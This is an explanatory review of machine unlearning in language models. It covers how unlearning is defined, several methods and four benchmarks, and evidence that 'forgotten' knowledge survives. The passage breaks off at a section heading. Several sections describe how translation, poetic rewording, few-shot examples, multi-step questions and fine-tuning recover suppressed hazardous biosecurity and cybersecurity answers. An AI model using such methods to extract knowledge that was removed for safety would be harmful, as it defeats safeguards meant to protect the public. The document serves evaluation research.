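# Indirect evidence of machine unlearning: proxy measures, model configurations and direct tests

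## What unlearning is meant to remove, and why removal has to be inferred

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model to remove chosen data, knowledge or abilities without retraining it from scratch. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to Cao and Yang, who coined it in 2015. Most of the early work was a response to privacy law. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a person can demand the erasure of personal data, but a company may already have trained a model on it. The goals have broadened with large language models. Some people want to remove copyrighted books, and others want to remove knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon.

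An unlearning method takes an *original model*, a *forget set* and usually a *retain set*, and returns an *unlearned model*. The forget set contains the data to remove, or examples of the knowledge to remove. The retain set represents what the model should keep. It is much harder to establish whether the unwanted data or knowledge is gone from the unlearned model than to check whether the model still generates text about it.

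### One silence, several causes

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses the example question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. A language model might correctly answer 1948, then no longer give the year when asked again after an engineer applies an unlearning method. At least seven states of the model are consistent with that observation.

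1. The weights, the numbers that training adjusts, no longer carry anything about the year.
2. The weights still hold the year, but the model now assigns that answer a low probability when the question comes in a familiar wording.
3. The method has scrambled the model's internal activity on this subject, so nothing usable reaches the output.
4. A new association, say with 1949, covers the old one.
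5. The model has learned to reply "I don't know" to questions of this kind.
6. The weights are exactly what they were, and a filter around the model blocks the answer.
7. The model is broken and can't answer questions about anything.

Most of these possibilities come from *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML that sorts what researchers call unlearning by its aim. The broken model also occurs in practice. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods on a model that had learned a set of news articles, and two of them reduced the model's score to zero on both the articles to forget and the articles to keep.

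*Suppression* means making a model stop expressing knowledge that its weights still store. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) define it as stopping the output while the influence may still be recoverable. Suppression and removal look the same in the model's outputs on the prompts that the engineer happened to try.

### Three things that could be gone

"Gone" has no single meaning here, and evidence for one meaning can be worthless for another.

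It can refer to the *influence* of particular training examples. Write $D$ for the training data, $S$ for the forget set and $A$ for the training procedure, which is random because the starting weights and the order of the data vary from run to run. The standard of comparison is the *reference model*, $A(D \setminus S)$, which has gone through the same training on the same data minus the forget set. An unlearning method $U$ is exact if the models it produces follow the same probability distribution as reference models do. Large models hardly ever allow that, so the usual definition, due to Neel and colleagues in 2021, permits some slack. For every set $R$ of possible weights,

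$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] + \delta,$$

and the same inequality must hold with the two probabilities exchanged. The number $\varepsilon$ limits how far the two probabilities may differ as a ratio, and $\delta$ is a small allowance on top. With both at zero the definition is exact again. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, no test of any kind could come out positive for unlearned models more than about 1.1 times as often as for reference models. That is a strong guarantee. It is also a statement about two distributions, and Xu and colleagues stress that agreement on a finite set of prompts doesn't establish it.

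"Gone" can also refer to *information* about a fact, wherever the model picked it up. Deeb and Roger treat the correct answer to a question as a random variable $Y$. The weights after training, $\theta$, depend on $Y$ because the training texts do. Unlearning has fully removed the fact if and only if

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. In the example, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 and every training text had reported that year, the weights after unlearning should look no different, apart from chance. The condition only works for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge, which is why the example pits 1948 against 1949 and not against 1066.

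Under this definition, when a question has two options, chance accuracy is consistent with removal, but accuracy well below chance is evidence against it. Suppose a method trains the model to name whichever of the two years is false. The model is then always wrong, but anyone who knows about the method can infer the true year from its answers, so the information has not been removed.

A model can easily retain the information in a document after the document's influence has been removed. If an unlearning method erased every trace of one encyclopedia article about the World Health Organization, the model would still retain the year the organization was founded, because that year appears on thousands of other pages.

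The remaining target is *behaviour*. The model should not produce certain outputs or help with certain tasks, whatever its weights contain. No dataset defines which outputs and tasks are covered, so someone has to decide. Yoon and colleagues point out that a request to forget Stephen King could cover his life, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the adaptations. A ban on help with bomb-making could cover only step-by-step instructions or also a good deal of ordinary chemistry. Behaviour is the only one of the three targets that anyone can observe directly, but only on the prompts they try.

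### Untraining, unlearning and a dispute about a word

Researchers have used "unlearning" for all of these goals, but Triantafillou and colleagues propose splitting the term in two. *Untraining* reverses only the effect of having trained on the listed examples, which is what the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ definition describes. *Unlearning* treats the forget set $S$ as a sample from a larger set $S^{\text{full}}$, which contains all training examples of a concept or behaviour. The standard of comparison is then $A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$, a model trained without any of those examples, and the method has to match this model even though it receives only $S$.

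A toy dataset of shapes illustrates the difference between untraining and unlearning. The forget set contains two circles and one star. Many other circles remain in the data, but few other stars. Perfect untraining gives the same result as retraining without the forget set. The model still predicts the two deleted circles correctly, because it has learned about circles from the rest of the data, but it gets the deleted star wrong. Perfect unlearning of "being a circle or a star" makes the model wrong on every circle and every star, including those outside the forget set.

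Lee and colleagues scored models by the overlap between their answers and the correct ones. On questions about the news articles in the forget set, the original model scored 63.9, and a reference model that had never seen those articles scored 33.1. For the Harry Potter books, the scores were 59.4 and 28.9. If the goal is to remove only the influence of the forget set, a method that reduces these scores to zero has removed too much.

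How much untraining should change depends on how strongly the model has memorised the examples. Feldman's definition from 2020, which Triantafillou and colleagues adopt, takes the probability that a model gets example $i$ right after training on everything and subtracts the probability that it gets the example right after training on everything else:

$$\text{mem}(A, D, i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{x_i\})}[f(x_i) = y_i].$$

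The difference is near zero for typical examples and large for odd ones, such as a picture of a cat labelled "chair". If a forget set contains only typical examples of some behaviour, untraining should leave the original model almost unchanged. Unlearning the behaviour from the same set requires a large change, so a single test can't grade both.

A membership inference test checks statistically whether a given example was in a model's training data. If it can no longer pick out the forget set, that is some evidence of untraining, but no evidence that the model has lost a dangerous skill, which it may also have learned from examples outside the forget set. Removal algorithms can have the same limitation. Goel and colleagues found in 2024 that algorithms which cope when the forget set contains all the corrupted training data fail catastrophically when it contains only the part that people have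 discovered. In the new vocabulary, those were untraining algorithms applied to an unlearning problem.

The definition of unlearning has a weakness that its proposers acknowledge. A handful of examples doesn't determine which concept they illustrate, and for an ability as diffuse as edge detection in images, there may be no natural $S^{\text{full}}$ to leave out.

Yoon and colleagues also want to keep the problems separate, but they assign the names the other way round. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for making a model approximately equivalent to one retrained with a precisely specified forget set left out, which Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. They would call everything else by names such as suppression, editing or alignment. Their strongest example concerns abilities that a model develops from its training data. A company trains a model, without permission, on mathematical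 reasoning written by another firm's model, and later has to unlearn it. The model could refuse every question in that dataset but keep the general mathematical skill it gained from the data. The retraining standard requires removing that skill too, to the extent that a retrained model would lack it. A test that checks only for refusals would not detect whether the skill remained.

Yoon and colleagues also describe an opposing, practical view that in many deployments the danger is exposure, so a model that reliably doesn't answer is enough. In *SoK*, a survey that divides methods by whether their aim is removal or suppression, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) think that suppression may well suffice in commercial products under expected use, and that developers may even prefer it. Yoon and colleagues accept this where the aim is to control outputs, but not where a law or contract requires the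 influence itself to be removed, or where the forgetting must survive later changes to the model.

Whether it is enough to suppress content without removing it seems to depend largely on who holds the weights. If a company serves a model only through its own interface and doesn't allow fine-tuning, it can keep its filters on and fix leaks as they appear. Suppression may be enough in that case, provided nobody describes it as deletion. Once the weights are public, anyone can train the model further, and a small amount of additional training is one of the ways supposedly forgotten content has been recovered. The fact that an open model doesn't answer is therefore weak assurance.

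### Methods that recur in the evidence

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a penalty for assigning low probability to the training text. *Gradient ascent* takes the same step in the opposite direction on the forget set. Nothing in its objective marks a point at which to stop, and it easily wrecks the model. *Gradient difference* adds the retain set as a counterweight and minimises

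$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight on keeping things intact. Ren and colleagues argue that what gradient ascent optimises is simply a higher output error whenever forget-set text is in the prompt. One finding they cite fits this reading: when researchers put a question from the forget set next to a question from the retain set, unlearned models failed on both. Ren and colleagues conclude that methods of this family intend removal and in practice suppress.

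*Negative preference optimization* (NPO) is a gentler relative. It treats the forget-set answers as responses that the model should disprefer, and minimises

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{\beta r}\right)\right], \qquad r = \log p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model under change gives to answer $y$ on prompt $x$, $p_{\text{old}}$ is the same for the original model, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the forget set. Differentiating shows that each step equals a gradient-ascent step times $2\sigma(\beta r)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. At the start $r = 0$ and the factor is 1, so NPO begins as plain gradient ascent. As the answer becomes less likely, the factor shrinks towards zero and the steps weaken. With $\beta = 0.1$, the setting in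 *MUSE*, the factor halves only once the answer is about 59,000 times less likely than it was in the original model.

*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) changes the activations (the intermediate values that the model computes) at chosen layers. It pushes activations for forget-set text towards a random direction, while keeping those for retain-set text close to their original values. This is intended to make the model produce nothing useful on the forbidden subject and behave normally on other subjects. Yoon and colleagues classify such methods as obfuscation.

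### Four benchmarks, two of them with a reference model

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses invented facts, so the experimenter knows where a model learned them. GPT-4 wrote profiles of 200 fictional authors, with 20 questions and answers for each. An experimenter fine-tunes a model on all of them and then has it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the facts occur nowhere else, fine-tuning the same starting model on only the remaining authors yields a proper reference model. Yoon and colleagues name two later studies that used the benchmark without the reference model and simply counted failures to reproduce the answers.

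*MUSE* uses models with 7 billion parameters and real text: BBC news articles from after August 2023 and the Harry Potter books. It has six criteria. Three concern the data's owner: no verbatim copying, no knowledge of the content and no sign that the text was ever in the training set. The other three concern the company that runs the model: keeping the model generally useful, handling large requests and handling repeated ones. The reference is a model fine-tuned on the retain set alone.

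*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) addresses hazardous knowledge; WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The version in the ICML proceedings has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, and the paper also introduces the unlearning method RMU. Unlearning counts as successful if the model scores low on these questions and its scores on general tests stay the same. There is no reference model to compare it with.

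*RWKU* (2024) does not have one either. Its targets are 200 famous people about whom existing models already contain a good deal of information. It tests the unlearned model with 13,131 probes: 3,268 sentences to complete, 2,879 questions and 6,984 adversarial prompts designed to elicit the knowledge. Another 11,379 probes check for damage to neighbouring knowledge.

The two benchmarks with a reference model both put the knowledge into the model by fine-tuning, which makes it practical to train a reference. The two that deal with knowledge from *pretraining*, the long first phase in which a model learns from its main body of text, have no reference model.

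### Why almost nobody observes the target

The most obvious obstacle is the expense of retraining. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, describe even partial retraining as prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of parameters. One retrained model wouldn't be enough to test for removal anyway, because the definition compares distributions and retraining varies from run to run. Maini and colleagues also say that the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ condition is hard to verify after the fact. They cite a proof by Thudi and colleagues that in certain scenarios nobody can audit unlearning even with a record of the entire training run.

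It often isn't clear what the retraining should leave out. Someone who wants a model to stop reproducing a song can name the song, but can't list all the quotations, near-copies and fragments, scattered over a trillion words of text, that let the model reproduce it. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and Khatua, 2026) tested ways of guessing this forget set by searching for such passages. The effects of the resulting sets varied widely across models and algorithms, and none of the sets suppressed only what the request had named.

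Engineers can't simply inspect a model's weights to confirm that a fact is gone, because no one knows where in the weights a given fact is stored. Some methods try to find the parameters that hold a fact and change only those. But Ren and colleagues report controlled experiments in which changing randomly chosen regions worked just as well, which casts doubt on whether the search had located the fact.

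Safety concerns also limit direct tests for dangerous knowledge, which would involve asking a model for something dangerous and checking whether its answer works. Li and colleagues instead wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge and removed anything that fell under export controls. They avoided truly sensitive material because publishing it would help the people the dataset was meant to stop. In their reading, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with misuse, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the pieces into a weapon.

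### The inference and its two weak links

So researchers measure a *proxy*, a quantity that stands in for the one that matters on the assumption that the two move together. It may be the share of forget-set questions that the model gets wrong, the result of a membership inference test, or the amount of further training that brings the knowledge back. Getting from such a number to a claim about a model in use takes two steps:

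proxy in the tested model → target in the tested model → target in the model in use

A model can do almost perfectly on a proxy measure of unlearning and still retain what it was meant to lose. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English and Korean text and a reference model on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference model's outputs, on both Korean and English, until the two gave nearly the same probabilities. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean almost perfectly. But when both models were then trained on Korean, it learned the language significantly faster than the reference model. A third model, trained to copy the reference model from random starting weights, had the same outputs as the bilingual model but learned Korean at about the reference model's pace.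 The difference came from what the bilingual model's weights had retained from its earlier training.

Most evaluations also require less than near-perfect agreement on outputs. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught invented facts to small models and examined unlearned versions that matched a reference model well on the wordings used in training. On new paraphrases, the loss on the supposedly forgotten facts was on average 2.82 nats (units of the natural logarithm) lower than it would have been for facts the models had never learned, so agreement on the training wordings did not show that the facts had been removed.

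What a result proves also depends on what unlearning was meant to remove. If the unlearned model can still reliably pick 1948 over 1949, that alone shows the information is still there. It doesn't show that the influence of a particular article has survived, since a reference model might do the same. A model's failure to give the year is weaker evidence, because it fits all seven states of the model in the opening example. It can support a claim of removal only together with tests that would have detected the other six.

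Whether a result from the tested model carries over to the one in use depends on the *configuration*: the model and its size, the origin of the knowledge, the settings of the unlearning method, the random seed and the numerical precision of the weights. Researchers choose these largely for convenience. Yang and Yeung needed 45 reference models, one for every combination of model and seed, so they kept to models of at most 1.7 billion parameters to make the work feasible. Many experiments first teach a model the facts that it will later have to forget. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026), a paper on outdated programming knowledge, acknowledges that this ensures the model has seen the target knowledge, but notes that the extra training changes what the model knew before. The extra training may also affect the test results. Deeb and Roger found signs that tests on fine-tuned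 facts overstate how well unlearning holds up for facts from pretraining.

Xu and colleagues observe that a deployed assistant can draw on document stores, caches and memories of past conversations. Any of these can reintroduce the deleted material, even if the model itself has truly unlearned it.

The benchmarks make it hard to strengthen both steps at once. TOFU comes with a reference model, which strengthens the step from proxy to target when the target is the data's influence, but its facts are fictional and the model learned them only during brief fine-tuning. WMDP and RWKU test knowledge that models acquired in pretraining, which is closer to the cases people worry about, but they offer no reference model to show what a score should be.

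## Scores on questions about the deleted material

Most published evidence about unlearning comes from asking an unlearned model questions and scoring its answers. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 72 papers from that year and found that 82% tested models this way, with some questions about the material to forget and others about the material to keep. TOFU and WMDP alone accounted for 31% of the papers. These tests take little compute and need neither a reference model nor access to the weights. The strength of their evidence depends on how different kinds of answer are scored and which questions the experimenters chose.

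### Three ways to score an answer

*ROUGE-L* measures how much of the correct answer's wording turns up in the model's answer. It is based on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come in between. If that series has $L$ words, the correct answer has $m$ and the model's answer has $n$, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{L}{m}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{L}{n}.$$

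TOFU uses recall. Other evaluations use precision or F1, the harmonic mean of the two.

*Answer probability* requires no generated text. A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it gives every possible next token a probability in the light of what comes before. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in the correct answer $y$ to a question $x$ gives the probability of the whole answer. Long answers would get tiny values, so TOFU takes the geometric mean over the $|y|$ tokens:

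$$P = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{|y|} p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right)^{1/|y|}.$$

For a ten-token answer, a model that scores 0.98 would produce exactly that answer about 82% of the time, and a model that scores 0.06 would produce it less than once in a trillion tries.

*Multiple-choice accuracy* is the share of questions on which the model picks the right option. With four options, guessing gives 25%.

### A refusal, a wrong answer and a leak

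One TOFU question is about the language the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in. The correct answer is "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience", which has 14 words if the hyphenated name counts as two. Here is how four possible answers score.

| Answer | Words matched | ROUGE-L recall | Discloses the fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct sentence with "Mandarin" in place of "English" | 13 | 0.93 | No |
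| "She mainly writes in English." | 3 | 0.21 | Yes |
| "I'm not sure I can help with that." | 0 | 0 | No |
| "always always always always" | 0 | 0 | No |

The only answer that gives the fact away scores far lower than the wrong one. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports it as the real output of a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters after NPO, with a ROUGE-L score of 0.20. Answer probability did not reveal the leak either. It had dropped from 0.98 to 0.06 because it measures how likely the model is to produce one particular sentence, and the model had switched to another. The string of "always" is also real output, from a model that had undergone gradient ascent and was answering a different TOFU question. It received a perfect 0.00 on every score in the test.

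Li, Wang and colleagues attribute the leak to what they call the squeezing effect. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, so lowering the probability of one answer raises the probabilities of others. Most of the increase goes to continuations that were already likely, and in a well-trained model those tend to be rewordings of the same fact.

Low multiple-choice accuracy can also result from refusals rather than lost knowledge. A model that retains all the relevant knowledge but refuses every question scores 0%, well below a model that lacks it and guesses.

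The ideal score is therefore not zero. In one example from Thaker and colleagues, a question concerns a TOFU author born in Astana on 7 February 1952, and the correct answer names Nikolai Abilov. A model retrained without the forget set, and so never trained on material about Abilov, answered that the author was renowned for historical fiction. That answer matches seven of the correct answer's 23 words in order, all ordinary words such as "author", "born" and "genre", so its recall is 0.30. A flat refusal would score 0, so treating the lowest score as best would rank a model that refuses above one that was never trained on the material. The *MUSE* reference models also scored well above zero.

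A refusal may be better for the user than an invented answer, and Thaker and colleagues leave that open. But a wrong answer is also weak evidence of removal. In *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) point out that many recent methods train the model on incorrect or irrelevant information. That adds knowledge and may leave the old knowledge in place. They propose training the model to spread its probability evenly over the options of multiple-choice questions, and report refusals on more than 90% of their probing questions and uncertainty at the level of random choice. An even spread looks more like ignorance than a confident falsehood does, but their method trains directly for that spread, so finding it afterwards is less informative than it would be for another method.

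### The first experiments that changed only the questions

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) applied two unlearning methods, RMU and LLMU, to Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. LLMU combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a penalty for drifting from the original model's outputs on other text. They tested the models on biology subjects from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and on WMDP's 1,273 biology and 1,987 cybersecurity questions. They then changed the prompts in simple ways. They placed five solved questions on an unrelated subject before the real one, replaced technical terms with common words, rewrote the question as a poem, or translated it.

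Accuracy rose in almost every case. In one case it rose by 1,750%, but only from 1.0% to 17.8%, which is still worse than guessing. The models' accuracy on just the questions they answered is more informative. The table gives percentages for four of the twelve combinations.

| Model, method and test | Change to the question | Accuracy before → after | Accuracy when answering, before → after | Original model |
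|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LLMU, WMDP cybersecurity | Farsi translation | 1.0 → 17.8 | 51.4 → 46.8 | 46.6 |
| Llama, LLMU, MMLU biology | Five chemistry examples | 11.7 → 39.6 | 57.2 → 64.3 | 69.6 |
| Zephyr, RMU, MMLU biology | Telugu translation | 9.7 → 29.8 | 38.6 → 31.2 | 64.6 |
| Llama, RMU, WMDP biology | Five elementary maths examples | 10.8 → 21.3 | 29.6 → 30.4 | 71.0 |

Dividing overall accuracy by accuracy when answering gives the share of questions the model answered. In the first row, this share rose from about 2% to 38%, and on that 38% the unlearned model did as well as the original model does on the full test. It may have answered only the easier questions, but a model without the knowledge should have been right only about a quarter of the time. The evidence that knowledge survived is therefore good for LLMU. It is much weaker for RMU. Zephyr went from answering a quarter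 of the questions to answering nearly all of them, but it was then right only 31.2% of the time, so most of its apparent recovery was guessing.

The way Doshi and Stickland chose their models also made this outcome more likely. They looked for settings that brought accuracy on the plain questions below 20%, which a model can reach on four-option questions only by avoiding the right answer or not answering. The exception was the published RMU version of Zephyr, which they used unchanged. It scored 14.6% on WMDP biology in their test but 31.2% in the WMDP paper, which suggests how much a score depends on how the evaluator determines which option the model chose.

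Thaker and colleagues used only harmless questions that an ordinary user might ask, not adversarial prompts. In one experiment they joined a TOFU question about an author to forget with one about an author to keep. They tested gradient ascent, a method that trains the model to prefer refusals, and ECO, which uses a classifier to recognise forbidden questions and then corrupts the prompt. A retrained model answers correctly about the retained author and invents something about the other. In the published example, the refusal-trained model declined to answer either question, while ECO's classifier failed to flag the pair, so the model answered both correctly. Averaged over the pairs built from TOFU's largest forget set, refusal training and ECO both did much worse on the retained question than when it was asked alone. Gradient ascent, usually the weakest baseline, scored about the same either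 way, though at a lower level.

In their second experiment, they took MMLU questions unrelated to the forget set and replaced one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in WMDP's unlearning texts. They first removed 265 questions worded with "except" or "not", where the new option might have been acceptable. The original Zephyr-7B generally scored slightly higher with the new option. After RMU, accuracy fell by nearly 30% on college biology and by 28% over all of MMLU, to nearly the level of guessing. This is a failure to retain knowledge, but if one term in a wrong option can make the model miss a biology question it could otherwise answer, a low score on questions full of such terms may have the same cause.

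The third experiment involved no unlearning. Thaker and colleagues filtered the output of a TOFU model, replacing it with an apology whenever the question or answer contained the full name of an author in the forget set. The filter caught 100% of the forget questions for the two smaller forget sets and 99.7% for the largest, where one question-answer pair gave only a surname. Accuracy on the retain set stayed at 100%. On WMDP biology, a simple classifier trained on half of the test questions cut accuracy on the other half from 63.7% to 31.7%, compared with 31.2% for RMU. These scores would pass for excellent unlearning, even though the models still had every fact in their weights.

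These 2024 papers covered few methods. They showed that scores could mislead, but not how much they usually do. Later studies have used many more questions and methods, and some have replaced rewordings of the deleted fact with questions about things that imply it.

### The same fact in another form

*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) tested the same facts about RWKU's famous people in four forms: plain questions, sentences with a blank, multiple choice, and questions whose answer the model had to spell out character by character. It used 12,294 questions about facts the model was supposed to forget. The score was the probability of the correct answer, without TOFU's adjustment for length. The results below are for Llama-3-8B, averaged over 100 people whom the model had to forget one at a time. *Rejection tuning* means training a model to answer "I don't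 know" to questions about the person.

| Form of question | Original model | After rejection tuning | After gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 46.1% | 19.3% (down 58%) | 26.5% (down 42%) |
| Fill in the blank | 77.5% | 51.1% (down 34%) | 39.5% (down 49%) |
| Multiple choice | 71.5% | 67.4% (down 6%) | 57.2% (down 20%) |
| Spelled out | 42.5% | 34.3% (down 19%) | 36.3% (down 15%) |

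Rejection tuning works best on the question format it trains on and has almost no effect on multiple choice. It also cut the probability of correct answers to plain questions about people the model should have remembered by 48%. The model seems to have learned largely to refuse questions in a certain format. Gradient ascent trains on running text, so its effect extends to fill-in-the-blank items as well as questions, but it suppresses particular tokens. It can make "1947" unlikely after a question about Stephen King's birth while leaving the model able to choose the letter A when option A is 1947.

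The scoring exaggerates the gap somewhat. With four options, a model that has no information about the material still gives the right letter a probability of about 25%, while the probability of a written answer can fall almost to zero. Gradient ascent removed 31% of the probability above 25%, and rejection tuning removed 9%, so the gap is smaller but the conclusion still holds.

Mistral-7B's results were similarly uneven, and one apparent success also damaged performance on the retain set. NPO cut the probability of spelled-out answers by 80% for the people to be forgotten, but also by 72% for the people to be remembered, because the model had mostly lost the ability to spell out answers.

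### Questions that take several steps

A question can ask directly who wrote *The Shining*, or it can ask who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance. In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026) built such questions automatically. They asked the original model about a person, turned its answers into a network of linked facts, and wrote questions that follow one, two or three links. They sampled 100 questions of each kind and tested 12 methods.

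On questions about the people in RWKU, unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered an average of 20.1% of one-step questions, 27.0% of two-step questions and 33.9% of three-step questions. The original model scored 98.6%, 97.2% and 84.1%. The unlearned models therefore kept about 20% of the original accuracy on one-step questions and about 40% on three-step questions. With the method that was best at forgetting direct questions, the model still answered 11.2% of them correctly, and 28.1% of the three-step questions. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Granite 3.2 8B showed the same pattern.

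Using another name for the person or thing in the middle of a two-step question raised scores by only 2.4 percentage points. With 100 questions, chance alone can move one method's score by about 4 points, but scores rose for all 12 methods, so there is probably a small effect. Prompting the model to work through the question one step at a time made no difference.

These results confirm that direct questions overstate forgetting, but they also weaken the criticism made in 2024. Shah and colleagues compared their ranking of the methods with the rankings from the older scores and found a rank correlation of 0.87 on RWKU and 0.79 on TOFU. Methods that do better on the old questions usually do better on the new ones, so the old scores seem usable for choosing between methods of this sort on these benchmarks.

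### Facts that give away the deleted fact

A model that doesn't state a deleted fact under any wording may still supply everything needed to infer it. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, tested this with 200 facts for each of two models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They presented each fact with the options "Yes", "No" and "Unknown", and counted the model as holding the fact if it chose "Yes" and the entropy of its answer, a measure of uncertainty, was at most 1 bit. They then collected the related facts that the model still held, up to three links away, and had OpenAI's o4-mini rate from 0 to 5 how well the deleted fact followed from them. They measured the effectiveness of unlearning as the average relative drop in that rating, where 1 is complete success and 0 is no effect.

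One of the facts was that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. Unlearning raised the entropy from 0.252 to 1.127, past the cut-off, and the fact no longer showed up on a direct test. But the model still retained the facts that the firm is known for its connection with Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. From these the judge inferred who had designed the building, though this was more a good guess than a deduction.

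In most combinations of model, method and training format, effectiveness fell by at least 20% once linked facts were counted, and in more than half it fell by over 30%. Some of these percentages mean little because the method had hardly worked to begin with. For example, a drop from 0.027 to 0.007 is a 74% fall. The result for NPO on Llama is more informative. Effectiveness fell from 0.690 to 0.585, while 94% of the answers about neighbouring facts stayed the same. Wei and colleagues also compared the judge with three PhD students on 50 facts and found strong agreement. The students sometimes missed paths in large networks, and the judge sometimes missed a chain of several steps.

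Their experiment also supports the finding about form. Full gradient ascent on Llama scored 0.157 on the direct test when trained on sentences, and 0.796 when trained on Yes/No/Unknown questions like those in the test. But training on questions left only 26% of the answers about neighbouring facts unchanged, compared with 95% for training on sentences.

A model that can still infer a deleted fact may not have failed to unlearn it. A reference model trained without the sentence about B+H Architects would still have both supporting facts, so the test can't show that the sentence's influence survived. The test measures whether the information is still accessible, and making it inaccessible here conflicts with the requirement to preserve other knowledge. Wei and colleagues observe that the supporting facts tend to survive whenever the neighbouring knowledge does. To pass their test, an engineer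 may have to delete true and harmless facts that nobody asked to remove, which could be right if the aim is to hide a home address but absurd if it is to hide who designed an office tower.

### New text close to the forget set

Experimenters can also test a model without asking questions, by measuring how it responds to new text on the same subject as the deleted material. *The Erasure Illusion* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) used generated text for this. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on the forget set, generated sentences that this training had made more likely, and altered them so that the model's internal representations of them were far from those of the forget set. They kept 100 fluent sentences for each forget set. They then used NPO and RMU to unlearn each of three kinds of material (a fantasy novel, toxic comments and WMDP's biology texts) from Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B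 and Zephyr-7B. They evaluated the 18 resulting models with seven metrics, most of them based on the probability of the text.

In 77 of the 126 comparisons (61.1%), the average score for the new sentences differed from the average for the forget set by more than half a standard deviation. This happened in 38 of the 42 comparisons for the novel, but only 22 of the 42 for the biology texts and 17 of the 42 for the toxic comments. In nine of the 77, the new sentences looked more forgotten than the originals, so forgetting failed to spread slightly less often than 61.1% of the time.

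Jia and colleagues designed the sentences as a stress test to break the metrics, so 61.1% doesn't estimate how often a metric would mislead on ordinary text. The test also has no reference model to show how probable the new sentences would be if the model had never seen the forget set. Sentences a model generates tend to be probable for that model anyway, which could account for part of the gap.

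An earlier experiment in the same paper used more realistic text, fan fiction. After Llama-3-8B had unlearned the novel, it often still showed signs of familiarity with fan fiction based on it, and more so the further the fan fiction's representation was from the novel's. But the model had also been trained on the fan fiction, which was not in the forget set, so a model retrained without the novel would show familiarity with it too. The result counts against the unlearning only if the request covered the story's whole world, which is Jia and colleagues' broader goal for copyright and safety.

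### When a disclosure rate is enough

Questions about the deleted material show how often a model discloses it when asked in a specified way, if the scoring checks each answer for the fact itself, which ROUGE-L doesn't do, and counts refusals separately from errors. The way of asking includes the wording, the format, any examples in the prompt and the method of choosing output tokens.

A model that discloses nothing in $n$ independent questions may still disclose deleted material at some rate $p$. The 95% upper confidence bound on $p$ is the value at which $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, or roughly $3/n$. That is 3% for 100 questions and 0.75% for the 400 questions about TOFU's 20 authors. The bound applies only to questions of the same kind as those sampled, so it does not cover translations or three-step questions if the sample had none.

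Scores on questions about the deleted material can be enough for a company that serves a model only through its own interface, especially if a fixed form turns every request into the same few prompts. The company can sample real requests and count how often customers see a deleted passage. Thaker and colleagues accept filters in that setting, as long as nobody requires the weights to match those of a retrained model.

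Shah and colleagues object that users and regulators care whether the content is inaccessible, and won't be satisfied by success with particular phrasings. They are right about open-ended assistants, where people often ask indirect questions without meaning any harm. A company can partly meet the objection by including such questions in its sample in proportion to how often people ask them. This doesn't address someone who keeps trying prompts until one works, because that person needs only one disclosure in a thousand attempts.

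## Statistical comparison with a model retrained without the data

A reference model retrained without the forget set can show how a model would have answered if it had never trained on that data, which a disclosure rate can't. Researchers either compare the reference model's outputs with those of the unlearned model, or try to detect from a model's outputs whether it once trained on a given example. The results depend heavily on the number of questions, the wording of the answers and the strength of the attack used for detection, even though they look more objective than counts of wrong answers.

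### How TOFU computes forget quality

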